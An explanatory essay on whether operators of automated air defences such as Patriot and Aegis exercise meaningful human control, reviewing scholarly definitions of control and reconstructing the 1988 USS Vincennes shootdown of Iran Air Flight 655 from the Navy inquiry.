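# Human supervision of automated air defences: what meaningful control requires and whether operators can provide it

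## How air defences engage a target and what their operators do

Air defence systems find, follow and destroy aircraft, helicopters, drones, missiles and, in some cases, rockets and mortar shells. Patriot, a truck-mounted American missile system, protects troops, ports and bases. Aegis is a similar system on the U.S. Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that defends a warship against missiles that have got past its other defences. At least 89 states operate air defence systems, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), which takes the figure from a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

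Computers took over much of the work because the targets became faster. In the Second World War, an American naval gunner followed an enemy aircraft by hand, with a sight that corrected for the distance the aircraft would cover before the shells arrived. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles left too little time for that, as Bode and Watts recount. By 1984, when the U.S. Army fielded Patriot, a computer could direct the search of the sky, sort friend from enemy, pick a target and launch a missile at it. Operators remained at the consoles, mainly to supervise. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and governments disagree about whether that supervision gives operators real control over what the weapon attacks, and much of the disagreement depends on how an engagement runs.

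Patriot is a convenient example because the U.S. Army has published so much of its procedure. *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an Army manual for crews, describes a battery with one radar, up to eight launchers carrying four missiles each, and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. During a battle, the cabin is the only part of the battery with people in it. Two of them sit at the main consoles, where one starts and monitors engagements and the other is responsible for keeping the battery from firing on friendly aircraft. A third person runs the communications. Up to six batteries answer to a battalion, which has a similar control cabin but no radar. The Army has since upgraded the missile and the software several times, but *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the same basic arrangement. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years'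 experience of Patriot and related systems.

### From detection to impact

People make some of the most important decisions before anything appears on the radar. During initialisation, the crew and the battalion enter the places to defend, the boundaries of permitted and forbidden airspace, and the criteria that separate friendly from hostile behaviour. The computer then applies these settings to every object the radar picks up.

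When an aircraft enters a battery's sector, the computer detects it automatically by steering the radar beam electronically across the sector and registering an echo. An operator can narrow the search or switch the radar off, but the Army advised crews to leave the search sector alone because changing it could only reduce coverage and delay detection.

Once the echo is steady, the software opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. It sends the track to the battalion, where another computer tries to match it with tracks from neighbouring batteries so that one aircraft does not show up as two. A matched track takes on the identity history that other units have recorded, so a mistaken label can spread along with a correct one. An operator can drop a track or order a fresh check of a match. Here too, the Army expected people to stay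 out most of the time, because the software repeats the check at intervals.

The next two steps, classification and identification, are easily confused. Classification determines what kind of object the track is, such as a cruise missile, and identification determines whether it is friendly or hostile. The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual on air and missile defence, treats classification as part of the larger process of identification. Classifying a track as a ballistic missile nearly determines its identification as well, because ballistic missiles follow a distinctive path and commanders generally treat anything on such a path as hostile. An aircraft that the software wrongly classifies as a ballistic missile therefore loses most of the protection that identification is supposed to give it.

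For an object classified as an aircraft, identification begins with a radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery transmits a challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should return the right code. In Patriot, a valid reply in Mode 4, an encrypted military mode, automatically relabels the track a "true friend", whatever its earlier label. A missing reply is much harder to interpret. The aircraft may be an enemy, or it may be a civil airliner, which carries no Mode 4 transponder. The battery may also get no valid reply from a friendly aircraft because the transponder has failed, the crew loaded the wrong code, or the battery's own equipment is faulty.

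Patriot's software therefore treats IFF as one item in a score. Under the scheme in the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, a track gains points when it meets friendly criteria, such as flying in a safe-passage corridor, and loses them when it meets hostile ones, such as entering a prohibited zone or jamming the radar. The computer adds up the points every few seconds and identifies the track as hostile, unknown, assumed friend or friend. The point values are classified, but crews could choose among three sets of them, for peacetime, rising alert and war, so the same flight might score differently depending on which set was in use.

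The Army preferred to let the computer identify tracks because it considered automatic identification faster and more consistent than manual identification, and because this left operators free for special cases. Operators could overrule the computer. For example, if a track that the software had labelled hostile or unknown answered in Mode 3, which civil air traffic control also uses, an operator might have to change the label to "friend" by hand. Commanders can also set rules that count a failure to reply against an aircraft. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual includes the lack of an appropriate friendly code among the conditions under which a unit may declare an aircraft hostile.

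The computer next ranks the threats. It estimates what each object is heading for and when it will arrive, and places the most dangerous eligible tracks in a "to-be-engaged queue" that both operators can see. Weapon assignment then pairs the target with a launcher or missile that can reach it. An operator may choose a target other than the one at the top of the queue, but must relabel a track as hostile before firing at it if it is labelled as any kind of friend.

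Depending on the mode, either the operator presses the engage switch to launch the missile or the system launches it without operator action. The system then runs the countdown and guides the missile by radio command. In the last phase of flight, the original Patriot missile relayed the target's reflected signal to the computer on the ground, which calculated corrections and sent them back. The crew can still change its mind during this time. An order to "hold fire" requires the crew to stop missiles already in the air if the equipment allows it, whereas an order to "cease fire" stops further shots but lets missiles in flight continue. On the 1987 system, an operator who switched off the radar would also destroy any missiles in flight, but would lose every track on the screen. A missile such as the shoulder-fired Stinger homes on its target by itself after launch, so the operator has no comparable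 link to cut. Finally, the crew and the computer assess whether the target is destroyed and whether to shoot again.

Throughout this process, the operators in the cabin see the aircraft only as a symbol, some figures and a label. Voice reports from outside may add information, but most of what an operator could use to question the computer's choice of target comes through that same computer.

### Patriot's two modes

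In semi-automatic mode, the computer proposes targets and an operator must authorise each engagement. This is called control in the loop. In automatic mode, known as control on the loop, the computer engages queued targets by itself unless an operator intervenes to stop it.

If an operator is unsure about a track and does nothing while trying to reach headquarters by radio, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches a missile in automatic mode. Semi-automatic mode requires the operator's approval to fire, whereas automatic mode fires unless the operator intervenes. Which mode is safer depends on what the track is. Waiting for approval may save a friendly aircraft, but if the track is a ballistic missile, people beneath it may die because of the delay.

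The two modes have different origins. According to Hawley, the contractor adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system of the 1970s built to fight the opening of a nuclear war. When Patriot entered service, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Its role grew after the Army assigned Patriot to stop ballistic missiles, because those engagements are too quick and complicated for a person to approve each step. Hawley objects that the mode is close to all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence its logic while it runs. They can still engage a target by hand, however, and an "engage hold" order stops the system from automatically firing at one specified track, although the Army uses that order mainly to prevent two units from attacking the same target.

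Identification has a separate setting, which makes the difference between the modes less clear. A crew can combine semi-automatic engagement with automatic identification. The operator then has to approve every shot, but the computer has already found the target, labelled it hostile and put it at the top of the list.

Partly for this reason, writers use the loop terms differently. Hawley considers an operator "in the loop" if they make all or most of the firing decisions. Bode and Watts reserve that phrase for people who deliberate about targets or choose among them, and they use "on the loop" for people who approve a target that a program has selected. They argue that when the system works at machine speed, required approval can become, in practice, a veto with a time limit. This is a strong argument when the console presents one recommendation and leaves the operator seconds to respond.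 Still, a semi-automatic system, unlike an automatic one, will not fire if nobody is at the switch.

### Who else controls fire

The two console operators follow their unit's standing procedures when they set the engagement mode, and they usually do not decide alone that a shot is permissible. The commander of the whole joint force holds engagement authority, the right to order or permit fire, and can delegate it downwards. American practice also separates command of a battery from control of its fire. Army officers train, move and supply the unit, while an area air defence commander, typically the officer in charge of the joint force's air operations, governs when it may shoot. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. Crews of short-range weapons against rockets and small drones work under much looser arrangements, because a request would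 take too long to pass up the chain of command.

Headquarters control also has two modes, similar to those of the Patriot itself. Under centralised control, a battery may not fire until a higher level gives permission. Under decentralised control, the battery may proceed under its rules while the higher level watches and steps in only to prevent a mistake or redirect fire. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* calls this "management by exception", in which controllers block prohibited engagements instead of directing every one. A headquarters and a crew can therefore both be on the loop, and each may assume that the other is checking. If all communications fail, the battery commander takes over responsibility and acts on the last instructions received.

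Standing rules narrow the choice further. Rules of engagement set out when forces may open or continue fire, and always preserve a right of self-defence. Within these rules, a commander declares a weapons control status for an area and a period. Under "weapons hold", units may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, which puts an aircraft whose transponder is not working in far more danger than the other two statuses do.

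Planners also try to protect friendly aircraft by publishing corridors, with set routes, heights and times. A pilot who keeps to them should be identified as friendly even without an IFF reply. For Patriot, this works only if somebody has entered the corridor correctly and activated it in the software. In 1987 the Army warned that neighbouring batteries with different settings could produce many conflicting identifications of the same aircraft. A pilot's survival may therefore depend as much on a staff officer's data entry as on what the operator does in the final seconds.

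### What supervision asks of a person

The operator's role in such a system is called supervisory control, in which the machine runs the process and the person sets limits, monitors and intervenes. Doing this well requires situation awareness, an understanding of what is in the airspace, what it means and what will happen next. Two well-known weaknesses make this harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss something because the machine has not flagged it. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events as time on watch grows. Hawley considers people very poor at the monitoring and intervention that supervisory control requires, and adds that operators who have only monitored for hours are slow to regain their understanding of the situation when something goes wrong.

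A person is nearly always present, and governments often point to that presence as the safeguard. American air defences have for years worked under a requirement of "positive human control", which Hawley complains nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials would declare it met with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". But the operator's presence did not control a shot if the same missile would have gone to the same target with nobody in the cabin. To judge whether the operator made a difference, one would want to know whether he or she had grounds for doubting the machine, had the means to act on that doubt, and would have been heeded.

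Outsiders can seldom make the comparison. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told the UK Parliament in April 2023 that researchers who rely on open sources generally cannot verify what part an operator plays in authorising a strike. It is easier to learn what operators did when a friendly or civilian aircraft is shot down, because investigators may afterwards reconstruct what the crew saw, what the system recommended and who had the power to stop the engagement. These cases are a biased sample, because there is usually no inquiry when an operator correctly refuses to fire.

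## What "meaningful" human control is taken to require

"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for supervision that is more than nominal. Broadly, it means people have enough information, time, understanding and power over a weapon to be responsible for what it attacks. Writers disagree about how much is enough, who must have it and when, so they may also disagree about whether a Patriot crew controls its battery.

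### From a campaign phrase to a list of elements

In March 2013, a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had concluded that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval, if its control system properly applied the laws of war. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 argued that the promise needed more detail. People always set some limits on a weapon's mission, so even a weapon that chose all its own targets would be under human control in the loosest sense.

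The group therefore asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set three conditions. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

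Air defences were an awkward case from the start. Article 36 acknowledged that ships' anti-missile guns already attacked automatically when their sensors detected certain indicators. The argument for their lawfulness was that the operator understood what would trigger the sensor and controlled where and for how long the system ran. Article 36 did not dismiss this argument, but it objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how strict those limits should be.

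UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the group with coining the term, and diplomats soon adopted it. At an early UN meeting on autonomous weapons, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*.

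Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, who ran Article 36, gave a fuller definition in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They started from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, does not have control in any substantive sense. If the second premise is right, requiring an operator to press the switch in Patriot's semi-automatic mode does not guarantee control.

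They then named four elements:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The system behaves as expected within known limits, fails without causing a catastrophe, and allows its users to find out why it acted as it did.
- **Accurate information for the user.** This covers the outcome the user wants, how the weapon works and the surroundings in which it will operate.
- **Timely human action and the potential for timely intervention.** A person starts the weapon while the information is still current, and there is some means of stopping it.
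- **Accountability to a certain standard.** Responsibility extends beyond the commander to the organisations that produce and maintain the system.

The third element can accommodate very fast defences, because Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene when events move too fast for people. They are stricter about who must exercise control, requiring someone at the tactical level to make a legal judgement about each attack. A general's approval of a campaign does not amount to control over the attacks within it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

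They concede, however, that the law does not say exactly where one attack ends and another begins. A crew that switches Patriot to automatic mode for a few minutes against a salvo of ballistic missiles could plausibly call the whole engagement one attack. That claim is much harder to defend if the crew leaves the mode on all night and the battery fires at several unrelated tracks. Article 36 (2016), in a companion paper, explained that the longer a weapon operates and the larger the area it covers, the less its user can predict, because people and objects come and go and the commander's aims may change. The group allowed that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land.

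### Rival accounts of what the operator must do

In 2014, another campaign group opposed to autonomous weapons, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, asked for a stricter standard. It wanted a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, replied that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a stone cannot be called back after it leaves a sling.

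Horowitz and Scharre, analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, started instead from weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy and asked what control over them consists of. They found three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Third, designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators are properly trained.

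An air defence operator can meet this standard without approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences that fire automatically under human supervision. In their view, people control such a system by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to activate it, and watching it so that they can turn it off.

This method is weak because it judges what is acceptable by existing practice. If a definition must approve every weapon in uncontroversial use, nobody can use it to show that one of those weapons lacks control. Bode and Watts later made a similar complaint about air defences. Horowitz and Scharre's footnotes cite the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 as a real example of an "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and no person is responsible. This example is compatible with their method only if the test applies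 to each crew separately. Trained crews may be able to control a type of weapon even if a particular crew, with poor information or training, does not. The fact that 30 countries own such systems is therefore little evidence of how many of their crews would pass. CNAS (2015) left open whether the UN talks should adopt the concept.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a philosophical theory of moral responsibility. Under this theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a phobia or a potent drug fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control.

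They call the first condition "tracking". The weapon and its operators must together respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One can check this by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave the right answers until it was shown a husky in the snow. Similarly, an air defence system that recognises missiles by their flight path may have an excellent record until a friendly aircraft appears on radar to follow such a path. The commanders' reason for firing is that a missile is coming, but the software responds only to the path.

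The second condition, "tracing", requires that at least one person among those who design and use the system understands both what it can and cannot do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers know a system's weaknesses but regard its use as the army's responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the system because they were poorly trained. On this account, the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no single person meets both requirements, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

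Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, and the operator's main duty may come earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that an airline pilot who relies on automatic collision avoidance has to establish beforehand, personally or through others, whether the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and that the designers have to make that check possible. By the same reasoning, an operator taking over a Patriot console would need to know how the previous crew had set it and what kinds of object it is known to misclassify, and the army would have to provide that information. The account is less helpful about how responsive to the relevant reasons a weapon must be, so its supporters can accept the requirement and still disagree about whether Patriot meets it.

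In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, argue that people must always perform three functions. They must catch malfunctions before these harm civilians, be in a position where a court could hold them criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. How closely a person must be involved depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how predictable it is, so Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons.

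They use a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with the numbering from their earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* The table adds the nearest Patriot equivalents, a comparison they do not make.

| Level | Who does what | Nearest equivalent in Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The operator picks out a track and engages it by hand |
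| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | The operator chooses from the queue of threats |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it | The operator approves the top track in semi-automatic mode |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Automatic mode with an attentive operator |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Automatic mode with nobody able to intervene |

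Amoroso and Tamburrini would make L1 or L2 the default for every weapon and let states permit less control only by international agreement. They would accept L4 only for weapons used solely to defend against objects, such as incoming shells and missiles, and give Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and the German gun system MANTIS as examples. They consider L5 incompatible with meaningful control unless the weapon's operation is limited so narrowly in time and space that a person has in effect chosen the targets.

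Patriot does not fit easily into this scheme, because it fires at both missiles and aircraft with people in them. In their earlier report, Amoroso and Tamburrini based the L4 exception on what the weapon protects (sites and vehicles with people in them), which seems to include Patriot. The later wording bases it on what the weapon shoots at, so automatic mode might be acceptable against ballistic missiles, but a person would have to choose the target when the battery engages aircraft in airspace shared with airliners. The crew can draw that distinction only if the software classifies the track correctly.

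Amoroso and Tamburrini do not consider a veto a strong safeguard. They warn that automation bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override decisions a machine has already made, and that faster weapons could leave only an illusion of control. For defences that must react in a split second, they suggest a special regime with better displays. These might use colour to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile, though this would help only if the operator had time to act on it.

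### Control before the console

If the operator has only seconds to act, people may have to exercise much of the control earlier. Accounts of control that cover a weapon's whole life cycle therefore include the work of those who write its requirements, test it, train its crews and decide where to deploy it.

A NATO research group known as HFM-330 spent four years developing one such account. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe its work. The group's working definition is that people can make informed choices early enough to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not. It builds on six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

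- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
- ability to change what the system does, either live or by setting limits in advance;
- time to decide and act;
- understanding of the situation;
- understanding of the system;
- ability to predict how the system will behave in its surroundings.

Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, follow these dimensions from law and policy through design, testing, training, mission planning and use to debriefing. They say the required speed may rule out live supervision in some cases, such as point defence, the close protection of a single ship or site. People must then exercise control in advance by restricting when, where and how the system may act, setting conditions under which it must abort, and working out what could go morally or legally wrong.

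The HFM-330 group also tried to turn the dimensions into requirements that engineers could test. One draft requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project must replace the bracketed words with a measurable criterion. This improves on a general demand for control, because a test team can check whether operators can make a decision in, for example, eight seconds. But much of the dispute is about how much time is sufficient, which the draft does not specify.

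Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, criticises all three of Article 36's original conditions. The law of war already requires attackers to gather information about their targets. Requiring a positive action for each attack gives up the speed that was the reason for automating. Accountability, in her view, matters after an attack and does not change how the weapon behaves during it. She instead looks for human control in design and development, in operational planning, and in the engagement itself. These stages affect one another. For example, an operator may respond differently depending on whether the designer made the console show a 95 percent probability that a target is hostile or a 5 percent probability that it is not.

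The life-cycle approach suits air defence, where so much depends on settings that people enter beforehand. But an army could use its careful design and planning to excuse giving people no real role at the moment of firing. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection to the Dutch government, which had argued that commanders exercise meaningful control in a "wider loop" when they plan an attack. They reply that the state owes civilians continuing care, but once the weapon is running, nobody acting for the state can respond if civilians appear. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also told governments that control in the wider loop does not capture what the law requires. Boardman and McNeish acknowledge the problem of "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy. That person can become a "moral crumple zone", an operator who takes the blame for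 a system they could barely influence.

Supporters of the life-cycle approach can answer that ignoring the earlier stages makes this unfairness worse, because blame then falls on the person with the least power. Not all of them claim that good planning is enough. Trabucco, for example, expressly declines to say that the stages add up to meaningful control.

Their answer is convincing when an earlier decision covered the situation that later arose. An engineer may have tested how the software handles a steeply descending aircraft, or a planner may have forbidden automatic fire while friendly jets were returning to base. Either would have exercised control over the shot without being there. But when nobody had foreseen the situation, only someone at the console could have exercised that control. If that person had no practical chance to intervene, the armed force should not count them as a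 safeguard.

### The case against a human in the loop

Some writers doubt that human control deserves its central place. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2022) objects to the assumption that a person at the point of decision will always make a weapon safer. She does not oppose human judgement as such, and she approves of the way a commander can give the Aegis system different instructions, known as doctrines, for different threats, with more human involvement for some than for others.

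Her most practical argument is that having a person in the loop sometimes makes the results worse. Ship defences, for instance, may have to react faster than anyone can think. Whether a person improves a given system is a question of fact, and if the system works worse with one, safety cannot be the reason for keeping the person there.

Simple arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Let *p* be the share of the system's recommendations to fire that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the operator stops, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the operator blocks or delays too long. Let *W* be the harm from one wrongful shot and *M* the harm from one missed threat. Requiring approval then reduces the total harm only if

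*p* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that the operator stops one of these but also holds up 5 of the 98 correct ones. Approval is then worthwhile only if a wrongful shot does more than five times as much harm as a missed threat. Approval is harder to justify in a saturation attack, because delays rise when there are too many weapons for the crew to handle each one separately. It is easier to justify when many friendly aircraft are flying and few threats are coming, because the system has more chances to be wrong. Automation bias lowers *c*, so a crew that approves almost everything adds delay and catches few errors.

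Davidovic is therefore right that a human veto can do harm, but this does not support removing it from every engagement. Her examples are mostly hypothetical, and she offers no trials comparing crews with and without a veto. Even if the machine were more accurate overall, that would not settle the matter. As Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, machines and people tend to make different kinds of mistake, so a person may catch an error that the machine would not. In air defence, this advantage depends heavily on whether the operator has information from a source other than the machine.

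Davidovic also argues that testing can weaken human control. When operators distrust a correct recommendation, developers change the display or the training until operators accept it. Developers may therefore end up with a system they have adjusted to produce agreement. This is a serious concern if the machine is right in nearly all the test cases. Developers could address it by including many cases in which the machine is wrong and checking whether operators reject its recommendations. Changes that help operators accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones improve their control.

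Her third argument is that there is no important moral difference between choosing one target and describing a group of targets, if the information is equally good. The argument is strongest for a gun that guards a ship against missiles for a few minutes. It weakens the longer the system runs, because the information the operator had when switching it on becomes out of date. People who believe that only a human may decide to kill a person will reject the argument whatever the results, but that belief has little bearing on shooting down missiles, which carry no people.

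Davidovic worries more broadly that pretended control distracts from better safeguards and from the possibility of not using a weapon at all. Hawley's account of officials who were satisfied with "a warm body" at the console suggests that this can happen. Operators can still be useful, though. An army can improve its software, air corridors and testing while also giving operators a veto where they have the time and information to use it.

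### Five questions to put to any case

These accounts differ on where control should lie, but they rely on much the same evidence. It can be gathered by asking five questions, first about the person at the console and then, if that person lacked control, about whoever made the earlier decisions.

1. **Did the person have independent information?** The adequate information that Article 36 asked for is not enough if all of it comes from the computer whose judgement is in doubt. A voice report, a view of the aircraft or a separate sensor can provide a real check.

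2. **Did the person have enough time?** The relevant period runs from when the person could first have noticed a problem to the last moment at which stopping the weapon would have worked. It has to cover understanding the situation as well as pressing a switch.

3. **Did the person understand the system?** This includes its current settings, its known faults and the kinds of object it confuses. Knowing which buttons to press is not enough.

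4. **Did the person have real power to stop it?** The equipment must allow intervention, and the rules and the chain of command must too. A veto is worth little if operators expect punishment for using it, or if another unit will fire anyway.

5. **Did accountability match that power?** Someone who could have prevented the attack should answer for failing to do so. If the operator could not have prevented it, responsibility should move to those who designed, approved or deployed the system in that state, and an investigation that stops at the console will have missed them.

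## Iran Air Flight 655 and the crew of the USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner accurately since take-off, and it did not fire by itself. The crew misidentified the airliner, and the captain, Will Rogers, obtained his superior's agreement to fire, held his fire for a time, and then turned the firing key.

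Most of the evidence comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship's data tapes recorded the radar tracks, the transponder replies and the buttons that most console operators pressed. They did not record what the captain and his two closest advisers did at their consoles, so the investigators had to rely on witnesses' memories for those actions.

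### Seven minutes

In 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, where the U.S. Navy escorted tankers. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had approached the frigate USS Stark, whose captain decided not to engage it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, as Bode and Watts recount. The Navy then told its captains that they need not wait for the other side to shoot first. In the last week of June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and American intelligence warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend.

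On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired towards the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, the USS Elmer Montgomery, closed on the boats at high speed and opened fire at 10:43, Gulf time. The air engagement ran alongside this fight (distances are in nautical miles):

- 10:47. Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late. Aegis detected it 47 miles away, heading towards the ship. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming out of Iran.
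- 10:48. The identification supervisor looked at the airline timetable at his console. It listed no departure for that time.
- 10:49. The ship began radio warnings on the military distress frequency, and a minute later on the civilian one. Nobody answered.
- 10:50. The supervisor's IFF indicator showed a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen. Meanwhile a round jammed in the forward gun. To bring the other gun to bear, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.
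- 10:51. Rogers's air-warfare adviser told the task force commander that an F-14 was 28 miles away and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless it turned. The commander agreed, provided the ship warned it first. He had no live data with which to check the identification. An officer in the control room jumped up and said "possible" commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.
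- 10:52. The aircraft passed 20 miles. The adviser asked to fire, but Rogers waited, because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it.
- 10:53. At about 15 miles the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting that the aircraft was losing height. He repeated this at every gap on the internal voice circuit, and by the end he was shouting. The adviser passed it on to Rogers.
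- 10:54. Rogers turned the key five seconds into the minute. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner eight miles away.

The firing sequence required several people to act. One operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than twenty times, but the requests failed because the officer who had to authorise them kept pressing the wrong buttons. That officer found the right one three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

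### What the tapes recorded

Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the testimony and the ship's message to headquarters that day. The tapes differed from both accounts on nearly everything that had made the aircraft look hostile.

| | Recorded on the tapes | Reported or recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode 3, code 6760, throughout | Mode 2, code 1100 |
| Height | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent, to about 7,800 feet |
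| Speed | About 380 knots near the end | About 445 knots |
| Course | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, just over 3 miles from its centre | Veering off its route to attack |

The Mode 2 reply was probably real but came from another aircraft. The supervisor's indicator accepted replies only from a chosen distance, set by the range gate. He selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the gate stayed over the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. Aegis, which ties each reply to a particular track, never recorded a Mode 2 reply from Flight 655.

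The airliner fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missiles hit it. Fogarty concluded that the ship's air control supervisor had remembered that altitude from the fall of the wreckage but thought it came from before the impact.

The taped radio warnings make the false report of a descent even harder to understand. In successive warnings, operators read out the aircraft's height from the system as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. People in the control room were broadcasting these rising heights less than two minutes before Rogers fired on a report that the aircraft was diving.

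Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on Aegis alone. Some analysts therefore class the case as "under-trust", in which an operator disregards correct information from a machine. Bode and Watts resist that label and attribute the disaster to how hard it is for people and machines to work together. The tapes support them in one respect, since the crew believed a single reply on one instrument and overlooked the steady record on another, rather than distrusting their equipment in general.

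### Explaining the false descent

When the testimony did not match the tapes, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is already sure what is happening unconsciously alters or rejects information that does not fit. They thought the Mode 2 reply had convinced the information coordinator that an F-14 was attacking, and that from then on he perceived an attack. General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of U.S. Central Command, found this the most reasonable explanation because the coordinator's own console must have shown the aircraft climbing.

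This diagnosis fits the coordinator's certainty and agitation, but it came from specialists who arrived after the hearings were over. Fogarty also allowed for two simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and listeners may have mistaken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his display. Three other men supported the coordinator's account, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was not sure that they had reached it independently.

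A rival theory is that Rogers was given data on the wrong aircraft because a track number had been reused. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. Within about a minute Aegis switched to 4131, the number a second frigate, the USS Sides, had given the same aircraft. A British warship's data link then applied 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft. *The Vicennes incident* examines the same possibility using Fogarty's unclassified data.

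The tapes partly support this theory. At 10:52 an operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a crossover of tracks in the data link, but a person could still have used an old number. The theory explains the later reports less well, because the coordinator testified that he reported the descent again at 11, 10 and 9 miles, and only the airliner was at those distances.

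The displays made a false report easy to believe. The large screens in front of Rogers and his advisers could not show height. The small console readouts gave it as a number, so an operator had to remember the previous number to know whether an aircraft was climbing. After visiting a mock-up of the control room, Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. Fogarty wanted height displayed there too, and a setting to make the IFF range gate follow the selected track.

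Still, the air-warfare adviser did not look at the correct height, which was on the console directly in front of him. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He knew these people and had found them reliable. Rogers had made this more dangerous by moving his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and putting an inexperienced officer at the coordinating console, whose operator would normally have checked such reports. The adviser also had to talk to headquarters by radio. Crist concluded that the arrangement had removed a second check, although he did not think Rogers could have foreseen it.

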